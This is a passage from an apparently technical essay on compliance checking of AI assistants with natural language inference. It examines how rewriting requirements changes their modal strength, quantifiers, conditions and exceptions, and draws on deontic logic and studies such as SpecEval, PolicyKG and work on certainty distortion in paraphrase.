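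The paper also explains that a description is false if it doesn't match the world, whereas an act is wrong if it doesn't match a command. The descriptive form leaves out this difference. A contradiction label shows only that the sentence and the answer don't match, so the modal tag is needed to show that the answer is at fault.

Besides satisfaction, philosophers have proposed bindingness as a substitute for truth (Vranas 2010, *Imperatives, Logic of*). The imperative "Go" is binding if there is an undefeated reason for you to go. The single-output description tests satisfaction, whereas the normative statement tests whether a policy puts the rule in force, which is closer to bindingness. Neither result determines the other, since an assistant can satisfy a rule that nobody has adopted or violate one that is in force.

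### Ross's paradox

In reasoning by satisfaction, one command follows from another if satisfying the first guarantees satisfying the second. The philosopher Alf Ross found that "Post the letter" then yields "Post the letter or burn it", since anyone who posts the letter has posted it or burned it. This is awkward because a person can satisfy the new command by burning the letter.

Standard deontic logic has a similar theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Weakening. With O for obligation and ∨ for "or", the derivation is short:

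1. p → (p ∨ q) is a logical truth.
2. Logical truths count as obligatory in this system, so O(p → (p ∨ q)).
3. If a conditional and its "if" part are both obligatory, so is its "then" part. Hence O p → O(p ∨ q).

Ross's paradox, the inference from "Mail the letter!" to "Mail the letter or burn it!", also has a conditional version, because "p or q" is equivalent to "if not p, then q". *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law. Alf Ross's Insights* gives the example that "Mail the letter!" would yield "If you don't mail the letter, then burn it!" Vranas believes that people's intuitions about the original inference conflict irresolvably, and considers it valid in a weak sense of support by reasons but not in a strong one.

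A rewriter can avoid the philosophical dispute but still faces the practical problem behind it. Consider the hypothesis "This answer includes a safety warning or recommends a herbal remedy." It follows from the faithful description, because it is true of every answer with a warning. But it is also true of an answer that recommends a herbal remedy and has no warning. Entailment in this direction shows only that C, the set of compliant outputs, lies inside T, the set of outputs that make the hypothesis true. C lies inside T for every weakened hypothesis that doesn't also exclude some compliant outputs. The hypothesis preserves the full requirement only if it also entails the faithful description.

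### When the condition never arises

An answer about train times neither follows nor breaks R1 in any interesting sense. *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I* (Vranas, 2008) gives conditional instructions three possible values. You satisfy "If you love me, kiss me" by loving and kissing the speaker, and you violate it by loving but not kissing them. If you don't love the speaker, the instruction is "avoided", whether or not you kiss them. Other writers call this third value "inapplicable", "void" or "bypassed". On an opposing view, which Vranas connects with the philosopher Michael Dummett, an instruction whose condition never arises is satisfied.

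Ordinary logic supports Dummett's side. A transcript without doses passes automatically, which is called vacuous satisfaction. This causes no false passes, but it can make a pass rate meaningless. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, R1's condition applies to 200 of them, and 150 of those have the warning. The assistant scores 99.5% if vacuous passes count, but 75% on the 200 answers where the condition applies. An NLI model trained on everyday judgments might also label the vacuous case neutral, since people rarely talk about "every answer that gives a dose" when there are none.

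Using two hypotheses avoids both problems. The first tests whether the requirement applies: "This answer gives a medication dose to a user who has not opted out." If it applies, the second tests whether the answer includes a safety warning. Under Vranas's definition of "and" for instructions, a transcript violates R1 if at least one answer violates it, avoids R1 if it applies to none of the answers, and satisfies R1 otherwise.

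Some systems merge the values. In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) represent norms as constraints in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. In their view, this also resolves Jørgensen's dilemma, since a constraint restricts which situations are acceptable and doesn't have to be true. "If Q, then p is obligatory" becomes a ban on any situation where Q holds and the program cannot establish p, so a situation without Q passes automatically. Missing evidence can also change the result. If the program assumes "the user has not opted out" whenever it can't find an opt-out, losing the settings file creates a duty to warn, and an answer without a warning fails instead of getting a neutral label.

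The third value also affects how we compare a requirement with its rewrite. Vranas uses the example of instructions for university applicants who have taken the GRE, an admissions test. "If your GRE score is at least 600, apply" seems to imply that applicants with at least 700 should apply. But someone with 650 who applies satisfies the original and only avoids the conclusion, so satisfying the original doesn't guarantee satisfying the conclusion. It does guarantee satisfying "If your GRE score is at least 500, apply", because anyone with at least 600 also has at least 500, yet this version places a new demand on people with 550. Comparing the outputs that violate each version gives the right answer in both cases.

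### What could falsify a "should" or a "may"

An answer with an unsourced statistic departs from R2, but it fails to comply only if there was no valid reason for the departure or nobody weighed its implications. The answer seldom contains evidence of either. A checker can list departures and leave a reviewer to judge the reasons, or report how often the assistant follows the recommendation.

No answer could be evidence that the assistant violated a "may" requirement. If the assistant may make jokes, it complies whether or not it makes any. The claim that it has this permission can still be false, and a rule against jokes would falsify it, since P p (p is permitted) means ¬O¬p (not-p is not obligatory). The suitable test is therefore a normative hypothesis with the operator's policies as the premise. Other parties can also fail to respect a permission, for instance by using a filter that deletes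 every joke.

Treating permissions like other norms can cause errors. Gupta and colleagues translate a permission to do p into a constraint that excludes situations where p is explicitly false. That may work for the idealised situations of deontic logic, but if applied to a record of actual answers, the constraint would make an answer marked "contains no joke" fail a rule that merely allows jokes.

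A limit on a permission is a prohibition that can be tested, so the hypothesis should describe the limit. For example, "The assistant may give a dose only after asking the user's age" becomes "The assistant asked the user's age before giving a dose."

### Compliance verdicts in SpecEval

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applied the compliance form to 16 models from six developers, using 118 statements from behavioural guidelines by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 prompts for each statement. A judge model received the statement and examples of good and bad responses, and returned true or false with an explanation. When each developer's judge model assessed that developer's models against its own guidelines, Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. These scores don't measure how often the models comply in normal use, because the researchers picked prompts to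 draw out both compliant and non-compliant responses. The models are also long out of date.

The project did include rewriting at two points. To find good test prompts, the judge turned each statement into a more detailed scoring prompt, then scored responses from 1 to 5. Drift here would mainly affect which situations were tested, because the judge saw the statement itself when giving its final verdicts. But Ahmed and colleagues had also expanded the short statements from Anthropic and Google by hand. Like the version by He and colleagues, their version of Anthropic's rule on freedom, equality and brotherhood turned a comparison of two responses into a duty to support these values. It also added that responses should "help users understand their importance".

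A single true-or-false verdict can also hide which part of a statement a response broke. Under one OpenAI statement, the assistant is to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, a user whose friend lay unconscious by a pool asked for CPR instructions. Three models gave them, and every judge marked the responses as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the statement's narrow language over its spirit, but the judges seem to have read the wording correctly. Separate single-output hypotheses would have made the conflict visible by showing that the responses tried to prevent the harm but gave more than generic advice.

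Problems with modal strength were harder to notice. Another OpenAI statement is that refusals "should typically be kept to a sentence", and a single long refusal can't break a rule about what is typical. The long refusals that the judges failed may still have broken the same statement's ban on preachiness, but a verdict of "false" alone doesn't show which rule led to it.

People also found these verdicts difficult. Three annotators labelled 60 responses as compliant or not, and their pairwise agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low values to most responses being compliant. Such an imbalance does depress kappa, but the figures still provide little evidence that people understand "complies" in the same way.

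### Requirements as premises in assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets its requirements, with claims at the top and evidence at the bottom. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2025) applies NLI to such arguments and to data processing agreements, the contracts that the GDPR requires between a company and those who handle data for it. It reverses the usual roles by making the GDPR requirement, with its "shall", the premise and a clause from the agreement the hypothesis.

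In one example, the premise is a requirement that the processor shall help the controller consult the supervisory authorities. The hypothesis is a contract clause containing a promise to fulfil any applicable data protection law, at the controller's request and expense. The pair is labelled entailment, but a legal duty doesn't guarantee that a contract contains any particular promise. The label means that the clause belongs to the same category as the requirement and complies with it. Using the clause as the premise and "The processor is required to assist the controller" as the hypothesis would at least test whether the clause imposes that requirement.

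The best model reached an F1 of 88%, compared with 85% for the best earlier classifier. Many of the negative training examples paired clauses with unrelated requirements, so a model could do well largely by matching topics. A contract under which the processor "may" assist would match the requirement's topic but not its strength.

For the multi-hop part, thirteen language models generated assurance cases from 20 GDPR requirements, and the researchers kept 1,000 of them. Each pair has a claim as the premise and an element lower in the argument, sometimes several steps down, as the hypothesis. Models did worse as the number of steps grew, unless the input included the claims in between. The direction from premise to hypothesis is again unusual, because in an assurance case the lower parts support the higher ones.

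These generated claims are also rewrites of requirements, but the quality measures would not detect drift in them. The measures count the parts of each argument and compare the shapes of the trees. For example, two models given the same requirement differed by an average of 2.9 pieces of evidence. Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge that their measures don't fully assess logical validity or legal soundness, so a "shall" could have become a "may" without lowering the score.

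### Deontological keyword bias

Keeping "must" in the hypothesis is also risky, because a model may respond more to the word than to the situation. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, inserted "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" into about 445 sentences from each of several datasets, then asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", meaning that it expresses an obligation. One dataset described everyday events, such as playing with a boy's toy cars. Another described people acting in a role, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed.

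| Share of sentences called deontic | Everyday, no modal | Everyday, with modal | Role, no modal | Role, with modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 6% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% | 6% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% | 98% | 100% |

The word "must" also raised people's obligation ratings of everyday sentences, but by less than it raised GPT-4o's. In a study with 100 participants, the average human rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33 out of 5, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The gap is exaggerated because people, unlike GPT-4o, could not give a rating below 1.

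Whether this is a bias depends partly on the question asked. "I must play with the boy's cars" sounds like a report of a trivial obligation, and a linguist might well call it deontic. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without a modal, although the modal still affected some other models' answers. The effect also largely disappeared in 110 scenarios where something prevented a person from meeting an obligation and the model had to judge whether compliance was still mandatory. With four labelled examples and a request to reason, the models labelled an average of 28% of everyday sentences with modals as deontic, down from 88%, while the share for role sentences stayed at 95%.

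None of these tests involved a premise and a hypothesis, and the models are old, so the percentages don't predict error rates in compliance checking, but they do suggest where to look for errors. If the premise is an answer, "This answer must include a safety warning" is a poor hypothesis, because the answer can't show whether a rule exists. A model that reacts to "must" might accept it anyway. If the premise is a policy, the hypothesis needs its "must", and a model might wrongly reject it because the policy states the requirement without a modal. GPT-4o recognised few role duties that were stated without one, and standards that follow Durusau and Knight's advice state many of their requirements as plain descriptions.

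A small test can show how a particular model handles "must." The premise is an answer that gives a dose but no warning, and the two hypotheses are "This answer includes a safety warning" and "This answer must include a safety warning." The correct labels are contradiction for the first and neutral for the second. If the model returns contradiction for both, it is processing the requirement as a description. If it returns entailment for the second, the label probably comes from what the model has learned about what medication answers should contain.

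## How rewriting changes the strength of an obligation

A hypothesis can have the right form for its premise and still be stricter or looser than the original requirement. Changes to the modal verb are the easiest to spot. The table shows five, using invented rules for the same medication assistant.

| Requirement | Drifted hypothesis | Effect | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant must refuse requests for another user's records. | The assistant refuses requests for other users' records. | Weakened, if read as a habit | Passes an assistant that grants one such request in a hundred |
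| The assistant must not disclose a user's address. | The assistant does not usually disclose users' addresses. | Weakened | Passes an assistant that discloses five addresses in 1,000 conversations |
| The assistant must report a suspected overdose. | The assistant is advised to report a suspected overdose. | Weakened | Passes a policy that only recommends reporting |
| The assistant should reply in the user's language. | The assistant always replies in the user's language. | Strengthened | Fails an English reply to a Spanish speaker who wanted to practise English |
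| The assistant may suggest a cheaper generic drug. | The assistant must suggest a cheaper generic drug. | Strengthened | Fails a policy that allows the suggestion but doesn't require it |

A model that rewrites a requirement as a description may replace the modal with "always" or "usually", because the description still has to express how strict the requirement is. But these words describe how often something happens, while a modal determines what follows if it doesn't. A prohibition corresponds to a frequency of zero, but no frequency corresponds to a recommendation, because whether a departure is acceptable depends on the reason for it.

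Strength can also drift outside the hypothesis, when a model fills in a separate tag that records modal strength. The hypothesis for R2 (the rule on citing sources) could be correct while its tag is wrongly set to "mandatory". Every missing citation would then count as a violation.

### Weaker demands behind the same modal

An obligation can become weaker although its "shall" or "must" stays in place. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, built a benchmark of more than 7,500 contracts containing deliberate flaws. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, insert the flaws, and their prompts gave it sample edits to imitate, including these:

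| Original | Edited |
|---|---|
| The landlord "shall ensure habitable living conditions" | The landlord "shall make efforts to maintain habitable conditions" |
| Contractors "must comply with local zoning laws" | Contractors "must make reasonable efforts to comply" |
| The company shall maintain security measures "that meet industry standards" | The company shall maintain security measures "that it deems sufficient" |
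| Employees "shall be provided meal breaks" | Employees "shall be encouraged to take meal breaks" |

In each pair, the rewrite applies the obligation to something easier. Let p stand for "the flat is habitable" and e for "the landlord tries to keep it habitable". The rewrite turns O p into O e. A landlord who phones a plumber about a burst pipe, and does nothing more when the plumber doesn't come, satisfies O e but violates O p.

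Strictly speaking, neither rule implies the other, since a flat can also stay habitable without any effort from the landlord. The edit also changes what evidence a checker needs. An inspector's report can show whether a flat is habitable but may contain nothing about the landlord's efforts. Similarly, suppose R1, the rule on safety warnings, is rewritten as "The assistant makes an effort to include a safety warning." An answer without a warning doesn't show whether the assistant tried, so a careful model would label it neutral, even though it clearly violates the original R1.

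The edit about security measures lets the company set the standard, so any measures that satisfy the company will do. The edit about meal breaks changes the action itself, so an employer could encourage breaks without scheduling any.

A program that compared only the modal verbs would approve all four edits. In a requirement record, the difference appears under "action", which is another reason to keep the original wording in that field. A longer sample edit changed several fields at once. It replaced the contractor's "must conduct quarterly safety inspections" with "may conduct periodic safety inspections", so the duty became a permission and the schedule became vague.

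Roy Choudhury and colleagues classify these edits as ambiguity, because it is unclear exactly what "reasonable efforts" requires. For a compliance check, it matters at least as much that the edited wording requires less. The edits are useful test cases, but they do not show how often a model weakens a rule when asked for a faithful rewrite, because the prompt here asked for damaging changes.

### Permissions classified as obligations

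A model that fills in the tag for modal strength has to classify the rule. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) tested a similar classification, but without a category for recommendations. Its system converts an institution's written policies into automatic checks on the institution's data. In one step, Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, classified 443 rules from the Asian Institute of Technology.

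The model's accuracy was 86.9%, with a Cohen's kappa of .709. Always answering "obligation" would have scored 69.5%, because 308 of the rules are obligations. The model correctly classified 290 of those, along with 46 of the 60 prohibitions but only 49 of the 75 permissions. It classified 22 of the permissions as obligations.

These errors matter because the system treats an unmet obligation as a violation, while a permission produces only an informational message. One permission that Kaewsawee and colleagues give as an example allows students to live off campus from their second semester. If the model mistook it for an obligation, the system would report every student past the first semester who still lived on campus.

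Kaewsawee and colleagues attribute the errors to the two meanings of "may", which can express permission ("students may appeal") or possibility ("fees may rise"). People also misread the word. In an audit of the human labels, the researchers found 12 rules they had wrongly labelled as permissions. In ten of them, "may" expressed a possibility within an obligation. The other two contained "may not", which the researchers relabelled as a prohibition. That is the everyday reading of "may not", but it would be wrong in a document that follows ISO's rules.

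"Shall" misled the model even more. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, its F1 for permissions was .038, close to the minimum of zero. Leases often grant permission with the phrase "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. On the institute's own rules, by contrast, a simple word-count classifier reached 90.3% after training on labelled examples. In consistently drafted documents, word choice is apparently enough to classify most clauses.

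The study involved no rewriting, so its error rate could overstate or understate the problem for rewriters. It could overstate the problem because a model can copy "is entitled to" into a normative hypothesis without classifying the rule. It could understate the problem because a model can classify a rule correctly and then word the hypothesis badly. Mistral 7B is also far weaker than current models, so 22 out of 75 is a poor estimate of their error rate. The kind of error is more informative than the rate, and a practitioner could start by checking every rule that contains "may" or "shall be entitled to".

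The study of keyword bias by Park and colleagues gives another reason to be careful with tags. On average, the models they tested labelled 86% of the everyday sentences with "must" as obligations, 79% with "should" and 64% with "have to". Park and colleagues suggest that the effect follows the strength of the modal. But "have to" had the smallest effect, even though it normally expresses a stronger demand than "should". How often a model labels sentences as obligations is therefore a poor guide to how strong the obligations are.

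### How often paraphrasing changes certainty

It is hard to find measurements of how often models turn a "must" into a "should", or a "may" into a "must", when they rewrite text. The closest large study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examines how often models change epistemic modality, the expression of how certain a claim is, when they rephrase a text. In one of its examples, a radiology report lists a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding. A model's paraphrase drops the "possible" and attributes the finding to the disease.

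The researchers gave five models 397 single-sentence scientific findings to paraphrase or rewrite as if for *The New York Times*, and 800 sentences from radiology reports to paraphrase or simplify for a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each original or its rewrite expressed more certainty. The researchers didn't tell it which was which. They showed it every pair in both orders and counted a tie if its two judgments conflicted. They also checked its judgments against those of human annotators. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with any change in certainty, slight or clear.

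| Task | Lowest rate among the five models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% | 64.0% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% | 38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence | 12.5% | 26.8% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the radiology sentences.

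Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty originals, because a mostly tentative sample could by itself produce more increases in certainty than decreases. On the scientific sentences, four of the five models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the low-certainty cases, while all but one lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the high-certainty cases.

Larger models did not consistently have lower rates. On the news task, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but in the GPT-5.4 family it was 44.3% for the smallest model and 46.1% for the largest. On radiology paraphrases, GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate of any model, at 11.1%, compared with 19.0% for the full GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

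Greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word, raised distortion by 9% to 20% compared with ordinary random sampling, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty. This is relevant to anyone who sets a model's temperature to zero to make its rewrites reproducible, because the model can then repeat the same mistake every time.

The researchers also had models paraphrase their own paraphrases five times. For scientific findings, nearly all the distortion occurred in the first round. For radiology sentences, it accumulated over the rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. One possible reason is that radiology reports contain about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word, which leaves more for later rounds to remove. A system that simplifies a requirement, splits it into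 parts and turns each part into a hypothesis also rewrites it several times, but these tasks differ from paraphrasing, and nobody has shown that their errors accumulate in the same way.

The rates were lower for whole documents. When models paraphrased, simplified or summarised scientific abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that researchers could match between the original and the rewrite. They increased certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it.

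### From certainty to obligation

The results on certainty apply directly to requirements that contain epistemic language. For example, if the rule "The assistant must tell the user that the combination may be dangerous" becomes the hypothesis "The assistant tells the user that the combination is dangerous," an assistant that follows the rule exactly could fail the check.

A rewrite can weaken a requirement by making its condition more certain. "The assistant must recommend seeing a doctor if the user may be pregnant" covers a user who mentions a late period. If the rewrite changes "may be" to "is", the rule covers only users who are known to be pregnant, and the assistant can fail to recommend a doctor to the user with the late period without breaking it.

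It is less clear whether the results carry over to the main modal of a requirement. One reason to expect them to is that English uses the same words for both kinds of modality. If a model has learned to drop "may" from "the drug may cause drowsiness", it might also drop it from "the assistant may suggest a generic drug". In either case, short edits that preserve the topic and sound natural are easy to overlook.

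But removing a modal affects claims and rules differently. "The user must have opted out" sounds like a guess from indirect evidence, so changing it to "The user has opted out" makes the claim more certain. Removing "must" from "The assistant must include a warning" doesn't make the rule stricter, and readers may take the result as a description of a habit. Removing "should" or "may" does make a rule stricter if a checker then treats the sentence as something that has to be true. A model that deleted modals would therefore strengthen recommendations and permissions while leaving mandatory rules unchanged or weakening them.

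The finding that models tend to raise certainty doesn't imply that they tend to make requirements stricter. But asking a model to paraphrase a requirement probably doesn't guarantee that the modal stays the same, even when the model is large and the text is a single sentence. The percentages come from scientific and medical English, and Belem and colleagues list legal text as a domain still to be tested.

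A direct test would take little work. One could write each of a hundred requirements in four versions, with "must", "should", "may" and "must not", have a model rewrite them all as normative hypotheses, and count how often each strength changes into another. Since only the modal differs between versions, differences in the results would come from the modal. Normative hypotheses suit this test better than descriptive ones, which are supposed to drop the modal.

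### Conventions of formal and journalistic writing

Models may imitate the conventions of the kind of text they are producing, but this proposed cause can explain at most part of the change in certainty. Science journalism favours confident statements, and Belem and colleagues found that some models adopted phrases such as "Researchers have discovered" on the news task. By the same measure, however, only 23.9% of the news texts that people had written about the findings changed the certainty, about half the rate of even the best model. This comparison is loose because the journalists had other goals and more context. The conventions of journalism also don't explain why models changed so many sentences when asked only to paraphrase them.

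Evidence on the language of obligation comes from Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, who counted modal expressions in texts by people and by AI models. Their list of positive modals consists of "must", "should", "ought to", "need to" and three forms of "have to". The models used these less often in every comparison:

| Positive modals per 10,000 words | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
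| Narratives based on news articles | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| Answers to questions | 21.8 | 29.2 |
| Short fiction | 7.6 | 25.7 |
| Student essays | 25.3 | 52.9 |

Across the narratives and the answers to questions, the models used "have to" about a third as often as people did and "should" about three quarters as often, but used "must" and "need to" slightly more often. Hart and colleagues conclude that models have learned the obligation language of formal, edited prose, in which "have to" and "can't" are less common than in informal writing.

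Their own test of this idea gave mixed results. If models follow the norms of published prose, they should come closest to human rates for the modals that became more common in books between 1960 and 2019. The correlation was weak but in the predicted direction for the nine negative forms (0.26), and in the opposite direction for the seven positive forms (−0.31). With so few words in each group, neither correlation is strong evidence.

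The word counts also don't show what a model would do with a requirement. In Hart and colleagues' study, the models chose their own content, so a story without "must" may contain no obligations, whereas a model rewriting a requirement starts from a sentence that already has a modal. The list of counted words also leaves out "shall" and "may", two of the most important words in standards and contracts. Still, if a preference for "must" over "should" carried over to rewriting, it would turn recommendations into mandatory rules.

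Many examples in NLI collections are short, present-tense descriptions of a scene, such as men playing a sport. A model asked to rewrite a requirement as "an NLI hypothesis" may copy that style and drop the modal, and possibly the exceptions. Comparing that prompt with one that asks for "a declarative sentence with the same meaning" would show whether calling the output an NLI hypothesis makes a difference.

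### Preference training and prior belief

Models may also learn to sound confident when developers train them on human ratings of their answers. Belem and colleagues cite *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which compared how models answered questions before and after such training. A preference for expressions of certainty appeared after the training, and both the human raters and the reward models (programs that predict their ratings) penalised expressions of uncertainty. This is good evidence about how models answer questions, but it doesn't show that the training causes distortion in rewriting. That would require comparing the same model's rewrites before and after training.

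It is unclear whether rewriting would strengthen or weaken obligations. Raters who like decisive answers might push a model from "should" towards "must", while those who dislike being ordered around might push it from "must" towards "you may want to". Hart and colleagues mention research that found ChatGPT stayed more polite than people in escalating disputes and attributed this to developers' efforts to make models behave well. If such restraint affects rewriting, it would soften obligations, even if the same training made factual claims more confident.

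Hart and colleagues put more weight on the training text than on this kind of tuning. Their main evidence is a collection of personal advice in which all eleven models, from seven organisations, used fewer positive modals than people did. The models' rates ranged from 13.0 to 33.5 per 10,000 words, compared with 47.9 and 51.0 for people in the two parts of the collection. A quirk of one developer's training can't explain a pattern in all eleven, but developers tend to want similar things from their models, such as tact and a measured tone, so similar tuning could also produce it. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that both causes probably matter and that their study can't separate them.

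Belem and colleagues tested a third explanation, that models make a claim more certain when they already believe it and less certain when they don't. They asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each scientific finding, then compared the answers with the changes in the rewrites. They found no meaningful relationship (a rank correlation of about −0.1, where 0 means none). Prior belief therefore seems to explain little of the distortion in factual claims.

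A model's expectations about what a rule should require might have a different effect. A model trained on thousands of medication leaflets may expect every dose to come with a warning, so it could turn "The assistant may include a safety warning" into a duty. It would be less likely to do the same with "The assistant may include a joke." The two sentences have the same modal and structure, so if rewrites strengthened the first permission much more often than the second, that would suggest the model's expectations about the rule were a cause.

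## How rewriting changes quantifiers, conditions and exceptions

A rewrite can keep "must" but apply it to the wrong cases. In R1, the rule on safety warnings, the quantifier, condition and exception together determine which answers need a warning. Changing any of them can loosen or tighten the rule, depending on where the change is in the sentence.

### Which way a change moves R1

For any answer a, let D(a) mean that it gives a medication dose, X(a) that the user has opted out, and W(a) that it includes a safety warning. The faithful hypothesis for R1 is then:

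∀a (D(a) ∧ ¬X(a) → W(a))

The part before the arrow, D, determines which answers need a warning. If a rewrite changes "gives a medication dose" to "mentions a medication", D covers more answers, so more of them need a warning and the hypothesis becomes stronger. If a rewrite broadens W, the part after the arrow, from "a safety warning" to "a safety warning or a link to one", more answers satisfy W and the hypothesis becomes weaker.

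Logicians call this pattern monotonicity. A position in a sentence is upward monotone if replacing the term there with a broader one always gives a sentence that follows from the original, and downward monotone if the same holds for a narrower term. In "every A is B", B's position is upward monotone and A's is downward monotone.

Broadening the exception X to "has opted out or is a nurse" weakens the hypothesis, because X is negated inside a downward position and the two reversals cancel out. This is easier to see in the equivalent formula D(a) → (W(a) ∨ X(a)), where the exception is a second way to comply.

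Input/output logic treats a rule as a pair of a condition and a duty, and has an axiom for each. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) gives these as "strengthening the input", which derives (b, x) from (a, x) when b implies a, and "weakening the output", which derives (a, y) from (a, x) when x implies y. Despite its name, strengthening the input produces a weaker rule, because fewer situations meet the stronger condition.

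| Change to R1 | Resulting hypothesis | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the class | Every answer that gives a prescription dose to a user who has not opted out includes a warning. | Weakened |
| Drop the triggering condition | Every answer to a user who has not opted out includes a warning. | Strengthened |
| Drop the exception | Every answer that gives a dose includes a warning. | Strengthened |
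| Add detail to the action | Every such answer includes a warning that lists side effects. | Strengthened |
| "Every" to "some" | Some such answer includes a warning. | Weakened if there are such answers; otherwise a false failure |
| Reverse with "only" | Only such answers include a warning. | Incomparable |

Changing "every" to "some" also changes the effect of later edits, because "some A is B" is upward monotone in both A and B, meaning it stays true when either is broadened. Narrowing the class from doses to prescription doses weakens the "every" version but strengthens the "some" version, so a second mistake can partly offset the first.

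Dropping a condition can loosen a rule as well as tighten it. "The assistant may give a dose only if the user has confirmed their age" requires the user to confirm their age before the assistant gives a dose. A rewrite that drops the "only if" clause removes that requirement and leaves "The assistant may give a dose", which forbids nothing.

### Moving "not" and "only"

Negation can reverse the effect of a change in wording. Replacing "prescription drug" with "drug" weakens "Every answer names a prescription drug" but strengthens "No answer names a prescription drug". A checker that compares only the two phrases can't determine whether the sentence became weaker or stronger.

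"All answers must not name a competitor" could mean that no answer may name one, or only that at least one answer must not. An assistant that names a competitor in 99 answers out of 100 violates the rule on the first reading and satisfies it on the second. The first reading implies the second as long as there is at least one answer, so a rewrite that changes the first into the second weakens the rule, and the reverse change strengthens it.

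Moving "only" usually makes a rule too lenient in one respect and too strict in another. For example, "The assistant must show only pharmacists the dosage table" keeps the table from everybody else. If this becomes "The assistant must show pharmacists only the dosage table", other people may see the table, and pharmacists may see nothing else. The rewrite in the last row of the table, "only such answers include a warning", has the same problem. It is true of an assistant that violates R1 by never warning anybody, and false of one that complies with R1 by warning in every answer.

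### One source or many

A modal can also take different scopes relative to a quantifier. Suppose R2 were mandatory: "The assistant must cite a source for each statistic." With s for statistics, r for sources and C(r, s) for "the assistant cites r for s", it has at least three readings:

- O ∀s ∃r C(r, s): every statistic must have a source, possibly its own.
- O ∃r ∀s C(r, s): a single source must cover all the statistics.
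- ∃r O ∀s C(r, s): there is a particular source, such as the company's annual report, that the assistant must cite for all of them.

Each reading implies the ones above it. An answer that cites two reports for two statistics satisfies the first reading but violates the others. The first is the natural reading of the English sentence, but a model could easily produce the third by writing "There is a source that the assistant must cite for each statistic." The description "Each statistic in this answer has a source" avoids this mistake because it has no modal for "a source" to take scope over.

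The order of "every" and the modal matters more for permissions than for obligations. In standard deontic logic, each of three identity checks is obligatory exactly when doing all three is obligatory. But a hospital may allow any nurse to take Christmas off without allowing all of them to. In symbols, P ∀n T(n) implies ∀n P T(n), but not the reverse, where P means "it is permitted that" and T(n) means that nurse n takes the day off. A rule that the assistant "may skip any of the identity checks" has the same two readings. Rewriting it as "may skip all of the identity checks" could remove a safeguard completely.

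### A condition and a list of duties

The requirement "The assistant must log the conversation and give the emergency number if the user reports an overdose" is ambiguous about whether the assistant must log every conversation. If c means that the user reports an overdose, l that the assistant logs the conversation, and n that it gives the number, then the assistant must make either c → (l ∧ n) or l ∧ (c → n) true. The second reading is stricter. If 50 of 10,000 conversations involve an overdose, and the assistant logs and gives the number in only those 50, it has no violations on the first reading and 9,950 on the second.

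A model that splits a requirement into one hypothesis per duty has to copy the condition into each hypothesis. It can easily fail to do this when the condition is in an introductory line above a list. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with using language models to extract rules from policy documents. When the models received one sentence at a time, the rules lacked details from the surrounding text, and the models did best with whole paragraphs.

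### Policy-to-Tests and its extracted rules

The Policy→Tests system looks for passages likely to contain obligations or prohibitions, then has a model enter each rule in a form similar to a requirement record, with fields that include the actor, requirement, conditions, exceptions and evidence. Further steps check and repair the rules, merge near-duplicates, mark which rules someone could test, and write example prompts for some of them.

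Datla and colleagues applied it to parts of the EU AI Act, the US standards agency NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the US health privacy rule under HIPAA, and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. For comparison, two people independently extracted rules from each sampled passage, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

The system was much better at finding the right passages than at filling in the form as people did. F1 for finding passages was between 0.75 and 0.84, but the average similarity of the fields, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.24 for the AI Act, 0.26 for the NIST and HIPAA documents, and 0.30 for Microsoft's. A separate comparison of two small models gives scores for individual fields. These are the results before any repair or merging:

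| Field | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Requirement | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Conditions | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Exceptions | 0.91 | 0.87 |

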